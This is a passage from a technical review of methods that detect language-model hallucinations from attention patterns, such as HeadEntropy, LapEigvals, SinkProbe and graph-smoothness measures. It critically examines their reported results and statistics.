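Yeats and colleagues tried to find out what kind of error the score responds to. They wrote questions with numerical answers in three domains (multiplication, dates in history and counting words) and put each answer into a fixed sentence that first repeats the question. They then damaged the responses in controlled ways and ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over them. For the attention score, the AUROCs at the most severe level of damage were:

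| Change to the response | Multiplication | History | Counting | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Response to another question | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Response cut short | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Response repeated with conflicting numbers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Each figure comes from whichever layer did best. The score detects wrong numbers moderately well within a domain and poorly when the domains are mixed, because it varies more between domains than between right and wrong answers.

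The strong results in the other rows may have little to do with hallucination. Cutting a response short raises average self-attention because the text is shorter, and repeating it lowers average self-attention because the text is longer. This effect of length alone could produce AUROCs near 1 and near 0. The result for irrelevant responses also has a simple explanation. A normal response repeats the question from the prompt, so its tokens can attend to the earlier copy, but a response to another question has no earlier copy to attend to.

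To remove such effects, Yeats and colleagues compared each response with six altered versions, in which the number was raised or lowered by 1, 2 or 5. From the response's score they subtracted the altered versions' mean score, then divided by the standard deviation of the altered versions' scores. This raised the AUROC for the smallest errors, across all domains combined, from 0.55 to 0.89. So the diagonal carries some information about correctness, but extracting it required knowing exactly where the answer was and having sensible alternatives to put there, which is much harder for an explanation of a disease than for a product of two integers.

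Researchers also disagree about whether high or low self-attention signals hallucination. Sriramanan and colleagues flag a passage when its score is high, and Yeats and colleagues also associate high self-attention with hallucination. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same score to models that write out long chains of reasoning, but treats low self-attention as the warning sign, arguing that a model reasoning coherently builds on its previous inference. This interpretation is odd, because building on an earlier inference should mean attending to earlier tokens, which lowers a token's attention to itself.

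Attention sinks further complicate how to interpret the score. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz point out that the more weight later tokens give to a sink, the less they keep for themselves, so strong sinks lower the score. They associate hallucination with attention that has collapsed onto sinks, which would make a low score the sign of error.

*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) uses the entries just below the diagonal, averaging each token's attention to the token immediately before it. For the example matrix, this average is (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35. In two layers of one model, certain heads had consistently higher averages when the answer was correct. The comparison used ten correct and ten incorrect answers, which is enough to suggest which heads to examine but too few to estimate how well the statistic detects errors.

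### HeadEntropy

The most extensive test of attention entropy is by Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*. Their method, HeadEntropy, rests on an argument about training. If p is a row of attention weights and s the scores that softmax turned into those weights, the derivative of each weight with respect to its own score is p_j(1 − p_j). The sum of these derivatives, which is the trace of the softmax function's Jacobian matrix, is

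$$\operatorname{tr}(J) = \sum_j p_j(1 - p_j) = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2 = 1 - e^{-H_2(p)}$$

For the example row, the trace is 0.21 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.46. A high trace means a small change in the scores would shift the attention considerably. Ostmeier and colleagues reason that training has settled the attention patterns behind well-learned associations, so an answer that relies on unsettled patterns is more likely to be wrong. High entropy should therefore indicate error.

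They checked part of this argument on five saved versions of OLMo-2-1B from successive points in training. For each pair of consecutive versions, they picked out the 10% of 1,000 trivia questions whose correct answers had gained the most probability. The trace fell further on these questions than on the middle 80%. The effect was statistically very clear but tiny, with a pooled change of −0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1. The trace did not show a corresponding rise on questions whose answers had become less probable.

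The inference from settled attention to a correct answer is even weaker, because attention can also settle when the model learns a misconception in training. A head that puts 0.98 of its weight on an attention sink has a trace below 0.04 whether or not the model's answer is correct.

For each head, the detector averages the trace over the tokens of the question, the model's written reasoning or the answer. The training-free version then averages over all heads to get the error score. The trained version instead feeds the per-head averages into a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero. Either version adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

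Ostmeier and colleagues tested five models on five datasets: TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several passages), MedMCQA (multiple-choice medical questions), FEVER (claims to check against evidence) and MATH. They labeled the answers the models wrote by matching them against reference answers. Across the 24 model-dataset combinations they ran, the training-free version averaged an AUROC of 0.736. LLM-Check's attention score came next with 0.685, followed by the model's own stated confidence with 0.655 and the entropy of its next-token probabilities with 0.646.

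The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | HeadEntropy, training-free | LLM-Check's attention score | Next-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.815 | 0.769 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.821 | 0.743 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.800 | 0.691 | 0.576 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.706 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 | 0.501 | 0.723 |

Three of the five models belong to the Qwen3 family, and HeadEntropy's lead comes entirely from them. On the other two models, HeadEntropy averages 0.63, while next-token entropy averages 0.71. On Llama-3.1-8B, HeadEntropy is barely better than guessing.

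A possible reason is that the Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before answering and Llama-3.1-8B did not. Ostmeier and colleagues stopped generation at 768 tokens and removed truncated answers from the training data but not from the evaluation. An answer cut off mid-reasoning counts as wrong and is unusually long, so a detector could flag it by its length without detecting any mistake in its content. Truncation may have been common on MedMCQA, where Qwen3-8B's reasoning averaged 505 tokens and its accuracy was 39%, against 50% for Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers made sampling more random, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell to 12%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of its errors must have been answers that gave no usable option. Rerunning the evaluation without such answers would be worthwhile.

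Training helped when the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions. The logistic regression then averaged an AUROC of 0.87, equal to a probe on the hidden states and ahead of one on Lookback Lens features (0.82), which compare attention to the prompt with attention to the answer. On datasets it had not trained on, it fell to 0.74, no better than the plain average over heads. The hidden-state probe's score on unseen datasets is unclear, because the paper gives 0.739 in its main text and 0.62 in an appendix. The abstract's claim that untrained HeadEntropy "matches" a transferred hidden-state probe depends on the higher figure. If the lower one is right, HeadEntropy transfers much better than that claim implies.

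Llama-3.1-8B is also a problem for the theory. A trained probe on its head entropies reached 0.88 on TriviaQA and 0.86 on HotpotQA, so the entropies contain a signal, but their plain average has almost none. Most likely, heads with opposite polarities cancel in the average, as they probably do in LLM-Check's summed score. According to an earlier version of the paper, the theory did not fully explain why some heads contribute positively and others negatively. The same cancellation could also explain why Dahlem and colleagues found almost no difference in average entropy on HaluEval.

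That earlier version also trained probes on the question tokens alone, before the model had generated anything. They averaged an AUROC of 0.74 across five models, against 0.63 for hidden-state probes on the same tokens. The question-only probes reached 0.79 on both TriviaQA and MedMCQA but only 0.60 on HotpotQA, where the prompt includes over a thousand tokens of context. With the answer available, HeadEntropy averaged 0.88 in that version, so the question tokens alone were enough for well over half of its margin above chance. The question-only signal presumably reflects how hard the question is. It can be useful, for instance for sending a question to a stronger model, but it can't reflect anything that goes wrong while the model is answering.

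### Entropy while a model is reasoning

Reasoning models often keep thinking long after they have found the answer. Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Further Reasoning Won't Help*, looked in the attention for a sign that a model could stop. They had Qwen3-8B work on 500 mathematics problems and prompted it for a final answer whenever it wrote "Wait". They computed the Shannon entropy of the attention in the last four layers for the most recent tokens, divided it by its maximum (ln k for k tokens of text), and summed the results over the heads.

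For 274 problems, they compared the entropy when the model first had the correct answer with the entropy at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way to that point. It stayed fairly level up to 80% and then dropped. In over 70% of cases, it was more than 10% lower at the correct answer than at the 20% mark. The growing length of the text cannot explain such a sudden drop, because making a text a quarter longer changes ln k by only a few percent.

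The model eventually got all 274 problems right, however, so this sample can't show whether entropy drops in the same way when a model settles on a wrong answer. The natural control would be problems on which the model confidently stopped at a wrong answer. The earlier measurements also came at fixed fractions of the reasoning, whereas the last one came just after the model had finished a line of thought. Some of the drop may therefore be due to finishing rather than to being right.

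Li and colleagues use entropy only together with the model's confidence, which is the average probability of the tokens in its provisional answer. After the first check, the model may stop only if its confidence is high and its entropy has fallen far enough since that check. If the entropy has fallen but confidence is still low, they add a small bias towards the provisional answer, and if the model keeps attending to its previous line of thought, they prompt it to try another approach. On Qwen3-8B, the whole system raised average accuracy by 3.2 percentage points over nine benchmarks and cut generated tokens by nearly 40%. These results show that entropy can be part of a useful stopping rule, but not how much it contributes.

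### Competition between candidates in memory

Another reason why diffuse attention might accompany errors comes from psycholinguistics. In theories of cue-based retrieval, a reader who meets a word such as "again" searches memory for the earlier event it refers to, and similar events interfere with the search. Ryu and Lewis compared this process to attention in transformers, with the query as the cue and the values as the items in memory. On this view, high attention entropy suggests that several items are competing for retrieval.

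*When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to ten language models that can process Dutch. In one of its short stories, Megan eats a yellow pear but does not eat a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The story is incoherent, but the earlier mention of an apple makes this easy to miss. The models' surprisal at the final "apple" was higher than in coherent versions, but lower than when the story had not mentioned an apple before. Human readers' eye movements show a similar illusion. Takmaz and colleagues used attention entropy to identify heads that behave differently in coherent and incoherent stories, and disabling these heads had effects that carried over between experiments.

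This account is more specific than HeadEntropy's because it concerns particular heads at the word where retrieval takes place. Averaging over all heads and tokens would mostly dilute such an effect. The evidence also concerns how models process stories that researchers wrote (144 short texts in the experiment about Megan), not false answers that models produced.

Interference should raise entropy only when a head divides its attention between the right and the wrong candidate. Weights of (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), for example, have an entropy of 0.95. If the wrong candidate receives most of the attention, as in (0.05, 0.85, 0.10), the entropy falls to 0.52, the same as if the right candidate had received the 0.85.

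## Laplacian eigenvalues as input to a trained detector

LapEigvals, the detector of Binkowski and colleagues, gives a probe many numbers from each head instead of one. The method has five steps:

1. For each token, take the average attention it receives from itself and all later tokens, then subtract its attention to itself.
2. Sort these differences and keep the k largest, with k between 5 and 100.
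3. Repeat this for every head in every layer and join the results into one list.
4. Reduce the list to 512 numbers by principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of inputs that vary most from answer to answer.
5. Fit a logistic regression to answers labelled right or wrong.

With k = 100, the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B produce 102,400 numbers per answer, while the largest question set has 10,000 questions. A logistic regression with so many more weights than examples could fit its training answers perfectly and still do badly on new ones. Principal component analysis reduces that risk, but it doesn't use the labels, so it may discard a combination of the numbers that varies little but indicates errors.

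Sorting makes the features independent of token position, but it leaves the probe with no information about which token a number came from or whether the same token ranks highest in two different heads.

### What the eigenvalues measure

For the example matrix, with rows (1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), the Laplacian eigenvalues calculated earlier are −0.23, −0.15 and 0. They are the diagonal entries of D − A, so the method doesn't need an eigendecomposition.

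A little algebra makes them easier to interpret. If m tokens come after token i and give it an average weight of r, its eigenvalue is

$$\lambda_i = \frac{m}{m+1}\,(r - A_{ii})$$

For token 1, m is 2 and r is 0.65, so the eigenvalue is ⅔ × (0.65 − 1) = −0.23. Token i's eigenvalue is positive if later tokens attend to it more, on average, than it attends to itself.

The last token's value is always 0, because no tokens follow it and m is 0. The first token is usually the strongest attention sink, but its value is never positive, because it gives itself an attention weight of 1 and no later token can give it more than that.

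A strong sink on the first token tends to give that token the smallest eigenvalue. Suppose every later token gives the first token 0.8 of its attention. The first token's eigenvalue is then just above −0.2. Each later token has at most 0.2 left for itself, so by the formula its eigenvalue can't be as low. If the text has more than k tokens, keeping only the k largest eigenvalues therefore drops the sink's eigenvalue first. The probe may still detect the sink indirectly, since a head that gives 0.8 to the first token has little attention left for the rest.

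Mathematically, the spectral approach adds very little to a measure of how much attention each token receives. Each eigenvalue is the average of a column minus one entry of that column, which can be computed without graphs. The eigenvalues also can't reveal a bottleneck, as the earlier four-token example showed. They do combine two useful quantities, the attention a token receives and the attention it gives itself. We need the experiments to tell whether that combination is better than self-attention alone.

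### How well LapEigvals detects wrong answers

Binkowski and colleagues generated answers with Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5 on six question-answering sets of 817 to 10,000 questions each: TriviaQA, NQ-Open, CoQA, SQuADv2, TruthfulQA and the question-answering part of HaluEval. Gpt-4o-mini judged the answers, and the researchers discarded refusals and other answers it couldn't judge. They trained each probe on 80% of the remaining answers and tested it on the other 20%.

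There were two trained baselines. AttnEigvals replaces the Laplacian eigenvalues with those of the attention matrix itself, which are the tokens' self-attention weights. It also keeps the k largest per head. AttnLogDet gives the probe one number per head, the sum of the logarithms of all the self-attention weights. The untrained attention score from LLM-Check adds those sums over all heads. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROCs on the test answers were:

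| | CoQA | HaluEval | NQ-Open | SQuADv2 | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score, untrained | 0.493 | 0.589 | 0.556 | 0.538 | 0.532 | 0.541 |
| AttnLogDet | 0.769 | 0.827 | 0.793 | 0.748 | 0.842 | 0.814 |
| AttnEigvals | 0.782 | 0.819 | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.843 | 0.833 |
| LapEigvals | 0.830 | 0.874 | 0.827 | 0.791 | 0.889 | 0.829 |

Among the trained probes, AttnEigvals and AttnLogDet score about the same, so a long list of self-attention weights per head is hardly better than a single summary of them. Adding the attention that tokens receive, as LapEigvals does, improves the score. Across three models and six datasets, LapEigvals beat AttnEigvals by 0.028 on average and had the best score in 14 of the 18 model-dataset pairs.

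Three of the four exceptions are on TruthfulQA, where the test set has only about 160 answers. An AUROC from so few answers has a standard error of 0.03 or more, which is enough to explain the reversals. The fourth is Llama-3.2-3B on NQ-Open, where AttnEigvals led by 0.001.

The lead over AttnEigvals is probably real, but the absolute scores may be a little high. Binkowski and colleagues tried several values of k and reported the best one, without mentioning a separate validation set for choosing it. They also ran each regression only once. The attention matrices cover the prompt as well as the answer, so the probe may respond partly to the question or to the length of the text, which none of these comparisons controls for.

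The preliminary significance tests are weaker evidence for the eigenvalues than they appear. On TriviaQA, the eigenvalues differed significantly in 91% of Llama-3.1-8B's heads, compared with 80% for the attention score. On CoQA, the figures were 87% and 40%. However, the tests counted each answer's ten largest eigenvalues as separate observations, while the attention score supplied only one per answer. With ten times as many observations, smaller differences become significant, and ten values from the same answer are not independent. This alone could explain the higher percentages.

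### Changing k, the layers and the temperature

On TriviaQA, using more eigenvalues per head generally improved the result, but the number mattered much less for LapEigvals than for AttnEigvals. LapEigvals with only five eigenvalues per head beat AttnEigvals with 100. This fits the interpretation above, since the largest Laplacian eigenvalues correspond to tokens that later tokens attend to unusually often, while the largest self-attention weights include the first token's, which is 1 in every head and every text.

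For all three models, a probe on all layers together also beat the best single-layer probe. The best single layer was hard to predict. For Llama-3.1-8B's LapEigvals probes, counting its 32 layers from 0, it was layer 14 on HaluEval, 15 on CoQA, 31 on NQ-Open and 29 on the other three datasets. Using every layer therefore avoids a search for the best one on each new model and dataset. A trained probe still can't be reused on a model with a different number of layers or heads, because its inputs would no longer match the ones it was trained on.

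The results in the table come from answers sampled at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At 1.0 the model samples from the probabilities it computed, and at 0.1 it nearly always takes the most probable token. Higher temperatures produce more errors, so to compare temperatures, Binkowski and colleagues drew ten balanced samples at each one, each with 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers. All the probes did better at higher temperatures, and LapEigvals did best at every temperature.

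They leave the cause open. One possibility is that sampling sometimes picks an improbable token and the model then has to continue from it. Such an error might disturb attention more than a confident one. If so, scores at a temperature of 1.0 overstate how well the detector would find the mistakes a model makes when it gives its most probable answer, which are more troublesome in practice.

Changing the wording of the prompt had little effect. Across four prompts on TriviaQA, LapEigvals scored between 0.882 and 0.895, AttnLogDet between 0.842 and 0.860, and AttnEigvals between 0.840 and 0.875. LapEigvals varied least, as Binkowski and colleagues say. The standard deviations recalculated from these scores are 0.005 for LapEigvals, 0.008 for AttnLogDet and 0.018 for AttnEigvals. The paper instead gives 0.05, 0.016 and 0.07, which don't match the scores and would make AttnLogDet the most stable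 method.

### SinkProbe

A year later, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz simplified the method into SinkProbe. They noticed that the average attention a token receives is its sink score, which other researchers use to identify attention sinks. A LapEigvals eigenvalue is therefore a token's sink score minus the token's attention to itself. SinkProbe skips the subtraction, sorts the sink scores in each head, and passes the k largest to a logistic regression. It also skips the principal component analysis, so we can see which heads and ranks have the largest weights in the regression.

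For the example matrix, the sink scores are 0.77, 0.25 and 0.20. With k = 1, SinkProbe keeps the first token's score, 0.77, while LapEigvals keeps the last token's eigenvalue, 0. The two methods can therefore keep different tokens after sorting, even though their full lists differ only by self-attention. LapEigvals tends to rank last the strong sink that SinkProbe ranks first.

The evaluation covered four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets, including two of mathematics problems, GSM8K and UMWP. The models answered at a temperature of 0.1. A program checked the GSM8K answers and gpt-4.1 judged the rest. All methods used the same five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the answers serves once as the test set. The results for Mistral-Nemo, the largest model, were:

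| | GSM8K | HaluEval | NQ-Open | SQuADv2 | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | UMWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLogDet | 0.797 | 0.797 | 0.750 | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.798 | 0.847 |
| AttnEigvals | 0.780 | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.745 | 0.815 | 0.779 | 0.826 |
| LapEigvals | 0.804 | 0.831 | 0.765 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.806 | 0.847 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.841 | 0.837 | 0.782 | 0.783 | 0.866 | 0.804 | 0.866 |
| MTopDiv | 0.813 | 0.837 | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.865 | 0.811 | 0.841 |
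| SinkProbe | 0.811 | 0.849 | 0.787 | 0.790 | 0.878 | 0.821 | 0.876 |

Lookback Lens and MTopDiv both measure links between the answer and the prompt. SinkProbe had the best score in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. It beat LapEigvals in 26 of them, by about 0.02 on average. Scores often varied by at least that much between folds, but every method used the same folds and the direction was very consistent. Subtracting self-attention, as LapEigvals does, therefore seems to hurt slightly. SinkProbe usually led the best competing method by around 1%. It fell furthest behind on UMWP with Llama-3.2-3B, where it scored 0.757 and AttnLogDet scored 0.809.

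As in the 2025 study, the reported scores are for the best k, here chosen from nine values. This helps SinkProbe and LapEigvals, but Lookback Lens and MTopDiv have no k to tune. Some of SinkProbe's narrow wins over those two could come from the extra tuning.

The results of the two studies are not directly comparable. Both tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions from TriviaQA, but the result for the untrained attention score rose from 0.532 in the earlier study to 0.678 in the later one. The later study used a different judge and a lower temperature, but the main cause might be that its formula for the score divides by the number of tokens. The result for LapEigvals changed less, from 0.889 to 0.874.

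### Why sinks might accompany hallucination

Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz suggest that when a model hallucinates, its attention collapses onto a few sinks instead of spreading over the input, its hidden states become compressed, and its output depends more on what it learned in training. They extend this explanation to other detectors, with varying rigour. The relation to LapEigvals is exact. For Lookback Lens, they acknowledge that there is no algebraic relation and note only that attention weight on a sink is unavailable to other tokens.

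SinkProbe needs few sinks. It came close to its best performance with k below 10, and improved most between k = 2 and k = 5. The heaviest sink is usually the token that marks the start of the text. From the third rank down, the highest-scoring tokens come increasingly from the answer, especially on GSM8K. These tokens are mostly punctuation, spaces and markers of the answer's format.

Some of these lower-ranked tokens may not be sinks. The last token's sink score is just its attention to itself, as with the 0.20 in the example, and the score of the token before it averages only two weights. Averages of so few weights vary a lot, so tokens near the end of a text will often have high scores without attracting attention for long. This would put answer tokens near the top of the list even when they aren't sinks. Ranking only tokens with, say, at least 20 successors would show how much of the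 signal depends on this effect.

To find the important sinks, the researchers also trained a probe with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. With ten sink scores per head, Llama-3.2-3B has 6,720 inputs, of which the probe kept 38 on GSM8K and 228 on UMWP. For Mistral-Nemo, it kept between 82 and 510 of 12,800. The weights were largest in the middle and final layers. Such a penalty tends to keep one of several similar inputs and drop the others, so the small number kept doesn't mean that few heads carry the signal. SHAP, a second method of measuring importance, spread importance over more inputs, but the top inputs were mostly the same.

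The evidence about value vectors is more indirect than the paper's summary suggests. The hypothesis is that a sink with a long value vector adds the same large vector to the hidden states of many tokens and makes them too alike. The researchers measured the length of the attention output at tokens the probe had identified as important, and compared wrong answers with right ones in each layer. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K and NQ-Open, the difference peaked in the same middle layers as the probe's weights, but the two diverged in other layers. The shared peak is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't show that the probe depends on sinks with long value vectors.

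A more direct test would be to check whether higher sink scores usually mean a higher probability of error, as they should if hallucination comes from attention collapsing onto sinks. The signs of the probe's weights could help check this, but the analysis sums their absolute values, which removes the signs. The researchers describe the relationship as a correlation and propose disabling heads to see whether hallucinations become rarer.

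### Free-Energy Signatures

LapEigvals and SinkProbe use no information about which later token attends to which earlier one. Khazem (2026), in *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning*, uses eigenvalues that do depend on it. The method, Free-Energy Signatures, averages the heads of each layer, symmetrises the result, and computes all the eigenvalues of the combinatorial Laplacian. It then summarizes them with formulas from physics, treating each eigenvalue as an energy level. The first of these is the partition function

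$$Z(\beta) = \sum_k e^{-\beta\lambda_k}$$

where β, the inverse temperature, is a number that the researcher chooses. (It has nothing to do with the sampling temperature.) Dividing each term by Z gives a probability p_k for each eigenvalue. From these come three quantities: the free energy, −ln Z/β; the entropy of the probabilities; and the heat capacity, which is β² times the variance of the eigenvalues under those probabilities.

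The example matrix has Laplacian eigenvalues of 0, 0.42 and 0.98. With β = 1, the terms of Z are 1, 0.66 and 0.38, which sum to 2.03, and the free energy is −0.71. The probabilities are 0.49, 0.32 and 0.19, which give an entropy of 1.03 and a heat capacity of 0.13. With β = 10, Z falls to 1.015, and nearly all of the excess over 1 comes from the Fiedler value of 0.42. Large values of β therefore emphasize the smallest eigenvalues. As β approaches 0, all the eigenvalues get similar weight and Z approaches the number of tokens, so these features can also encode text length.

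Khazem adds the spectral form factor, which measures how the eigenvalues are spaced. After rescaling them so that the average gap is 1, it is

$$g(t) = \frac{1}{n^2}\left|\sum_k e^{-it\lambda_k}\right|^2$$

Each layer contributes 90 features, 60 from the three thermodynamic quantities at 20 values of β each and 30 from the 30 values of t. A model with 32 layers therefore has 2,880 features, which go into a logistic regression.

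The interest in spacing comes from random matrix theory. In a large symmetric matrix of random numbers, neighbouring eigenvalues are seldom very close together, whereas small gaps are common when eigenvalues are independent. The average ratio of the smaller to the larger of two neighbouring gaps is about 0.536 for the random matrix and 0.386 for independent eigenvalues. Khazem hypothesises that attention mixes information widely during sound reasoning, which gives spacing like that of the random matrix, and breaks into weakly connected local patterns during hallucination, which gives spacing like that of independent eigenvalues.

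On synthetic matrices, the gap ratio distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of 0.994, which confirms the mathematics but is not evidence about language models. For Llama-3-8B on HaluEval, the form factor followed the random-matrix curve for correct answers and decayed smoothly for hallucinations. The relationship reversed on the two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH-500. Khazem regards the reversal as a property of the task, but if random-matrix spacing indicates healthy reasoning, correct answers should show it on the benchmarks that involve the most reasoning.

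Khazem tested the method on six models and six datasets. The trained probe averaged an AUROC of 0.763, compared with 0.739 for a probe on four graph statistics that Noël proposed, 0.698 for LapEigvals and 0.639 for perplexity. In the introduction, Khazem claims a lead of 6.5 points over the strongest spectral baseline, but that is the lead over LapEigvals. The strongest is Noël's probe, and the lead over it is 2.4 points. An untrained score, which measures how far the form factor departs from the random-matrix curve, averaged 0.71, but it still needs some labels for each task to determine its polarity.

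The comparison with LapEigvals is doubtful. Like Dahlem and colleagues, Khazem wrongly describes LapEigvals as using a symmetrised Laplacian. If the baseline followed that description, it was a different method, and the 0.698 result is weak evidence of how the original performs. It is also odd that a trained LapEigvals probe did worse than the untrained score. A fair comparison would run the original formula, with all heads separate, on the same answers.

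Each model generates its own answers, but the HaluEval labels describe the answers supplied with the benchmark. Those labels would be nearly useless for the model's own answers, and no detector using them should reach the reported 0.86. The HaluEval results therefore probably come from forced scoring, in which case they belong with those of Dahlem and colleagues rather than with tests on a model's own mistakes.

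Khazem also proves a lower bound on the untrained score's AUROC, based on the difference between the average scores of right and wrong answers. The proof idea is sound, but with the reported differences, the bound is at most 0.31 even before subtracting the allowance for sampling error. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the bound has no practical value.

The result on transfer between models is the hardest to accept. A probe trained on Llama-3-8B and applied to the five other models without retraining averaged an AUROC of 0.833 over the six datasets, compared with 0.763 for probes trained and tested on the same model. On MATH-500 the scores were 0.840 and 0.683. Leaving Llama-3-8B out of the average can't explain the MATH-500 gap, because the other five models would have averaged only 0.82 even if Llama-3-8B's own AUROC had been 0. The six models also have different numbers of layers,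 so a probe with 90 inputs per layer needs some rule for matching them, and the main text doesn't describe one. Until someone reproduces these figures, the 2.4-point advantage is weak evidence that the whole spectrum contains more information than a few statistics of it. The method also takes more computation, because the work of finding the eigenvalues grows with the cube of the text's length, while LapEigvals and SinkProbe only have to add up columns.

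## Smoothness, frequency and connectivity measures

LapEigvals, SinkProbe and Free-Energy Signatures take all their inputs from the attention matrix. Another group of measures also uses the tokens' hidden states, to quantify how much those states differ between tokens that attention links strongly. Noël, who wrote most of the papers on these measures, expects the differences to be small when a model processes sound reasoning and larger when the reasoning is unsound.

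### Hidden states on the attention graph

The measures come from graph signal processing, which studies numbers attached to the nodes of a graph. Suppose first that each token i has a single number x_i. The Dirichlet energy is the same sum that defines the Fiedler value:

$$E = x^\top L x = \sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,(x_i - x_j)^2$$

It is low when strongly linked tokens have similar numbers. A hidden state is a vector rather than a single number, so the calculation runs on each coordinate separately and adds the results, which amounts to replacing (x_i − x_j)² with the squared distance between the two hidden states.

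Energy also grows with the size of the hidden states, so Noël divides it by the largest value it could have had:

$$\text{smoothness} = 1 - \frac{E}{\lambda_N \lVert X \rVert^2}$$

Here λ_N is the largest eigenvalue of the Laplacian and ‖X‖² is the sum of all the squared entries in the hidden states.

Two further measures split the hidden states among the Laplacian's eigenvectors. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues change little between linked tokens and those with large eigenvalues change a lot, so by analogy with sound they count as low and high frequencies. If e_m is the energy (the sum of squares) that falls on eigenvector m, and p_m is its share of the total, then

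$$\text{HFER} = \sum_{m > N/2} p_m, \qquad \text{spectral entropy} = -\sum_m p_m \ln p_m$$

HFER is the share of energy in the upper half of the frequencies. Spectral entropy is low when most of the energy is concentrated in a few eigenvectors and high when it is spread across many.

The symmetrised example graph has link weights of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.05 and a largest eigenvalue of 0.978. For the signal (1, 1, 0), the two pairs of nodes with different values contribute 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.40 to the energy. The maximum energy is 0.978 × 2 = 1.96, so smoothness is 1 − 0.40/1.96, or about 0.80. For (1, −1, 0), the energy is 0.3 × 4 + 0.35 + 0.05 = 1.60 and smoothness is about 0.18.

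| Signal | Dirichlet energy | Smoothness | HFER | Spectral entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| (1, −1, 0) | 1.60 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.63 |

The first three measures rank the signals in the same order of roughness, but spectral entropy does not. It is highest for the middle signal because the roughest one has no energy at the lowest frequency. High spectral entropy therefore does not indicate roughness by itself.

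The Fiedler value, which usually appears alongside these measures, does not involve the hidden states. It is 0.42 for all three signals.

Attention sinks can strongly affect HFER. In the earlier example, each of 499 later tokens gives the first token 0.8 of its attention. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue then lies almost entirely on the first token, so 99.8% of the energy in that token's hidden state counts as high-frequency. HFER can therefore rise or fall simply because the first token's hidden state has a larger or smaller norm relative to the others.

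### Names that change meaning

*A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Noël, 2025) defines a "smoothness index" as the energy divided by ‖X‖², without subtracting the result from 1. The index is 0.20 for (1, 1, 0) and 0.80 for (1, −1, 0), so a high value means a rough signal, but the paper describes a rising index as increasing smoothness. Anyone comparing its values with those in the later papers has to check the formula behind each number.

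"Spectral entropy" is an equally unreliable label. Noël computes it, like HFER, with different Laplacians and signals in different papers, and Khazem's version uses only the eigenvalues and no hidden states. Noël also attributes the higher spectral entropy of valid proofs to more uniform attention, but that uniformity is what attention entropy measures. The three signals in the table have the same attention matrix, and so the same attention entropy, but their spectral entropies range from 0 to 0.85.

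A more serious problem is that some reported values of the later smoothness measure are impossible under its published formula. The energy is a sum of squares with non-negative weights, so it can't be negative, and it can't exceed λ_N‖X‖². Smoothness must therefore lie between 0 and 1, even in the "degenerate cases" where Noël allows negative values. Yet he reports an average smoothness for invalid proofs of −0.14 at layer 22 of Phi-3.5-mini, and 1.012 at layer 9 of Llama-3.2-3B. Rounding errors might explain the second figure but probably not the first. Most likely the code computed something other than the published formula. This matters because the largest effect in the study, on Phi-3.5-mini, is a difference in smoothness.

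### Valid and invalid proofs

That study, *Geometry of Reason*, uses 454 proofs of competition problems from the MiniF2F benchmark. The proofs are in Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker. People wrote the 154 valid proofs, and language models wrote the other 300, all of which Lean rejected. Noël ran seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters over the finished proofs, so the study uses forced scoring.

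The classifier is a single threshold on one measure at one layer. Noël calls it training-free, but he uses labels to choose the measure, the layer, the threshold and the side of the threshold that indicates an error. The table gives the measure with the largest effect in each model, along with two estimates of accuracy on proofs that played no part in these choices:

| Model | Best measure | Size of d | Nested cross-validation | Held-out test |
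|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Fiedler value, layer 0 | 3.02 | 83.9% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HFER, layer 11 | 2.97 | 82.8% | 83.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HFER, layer 30 | 3.00 | 85.9% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Spectral entropy, layer 0 | 2.93 | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HFER, layer 26 | 2.43 | 85.0% | 80.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Smoothness, layer 25 | 3.30 | 84.8% | 75.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Smoothness, layer 26 | 2.09 | 83.9% | 73.6% |

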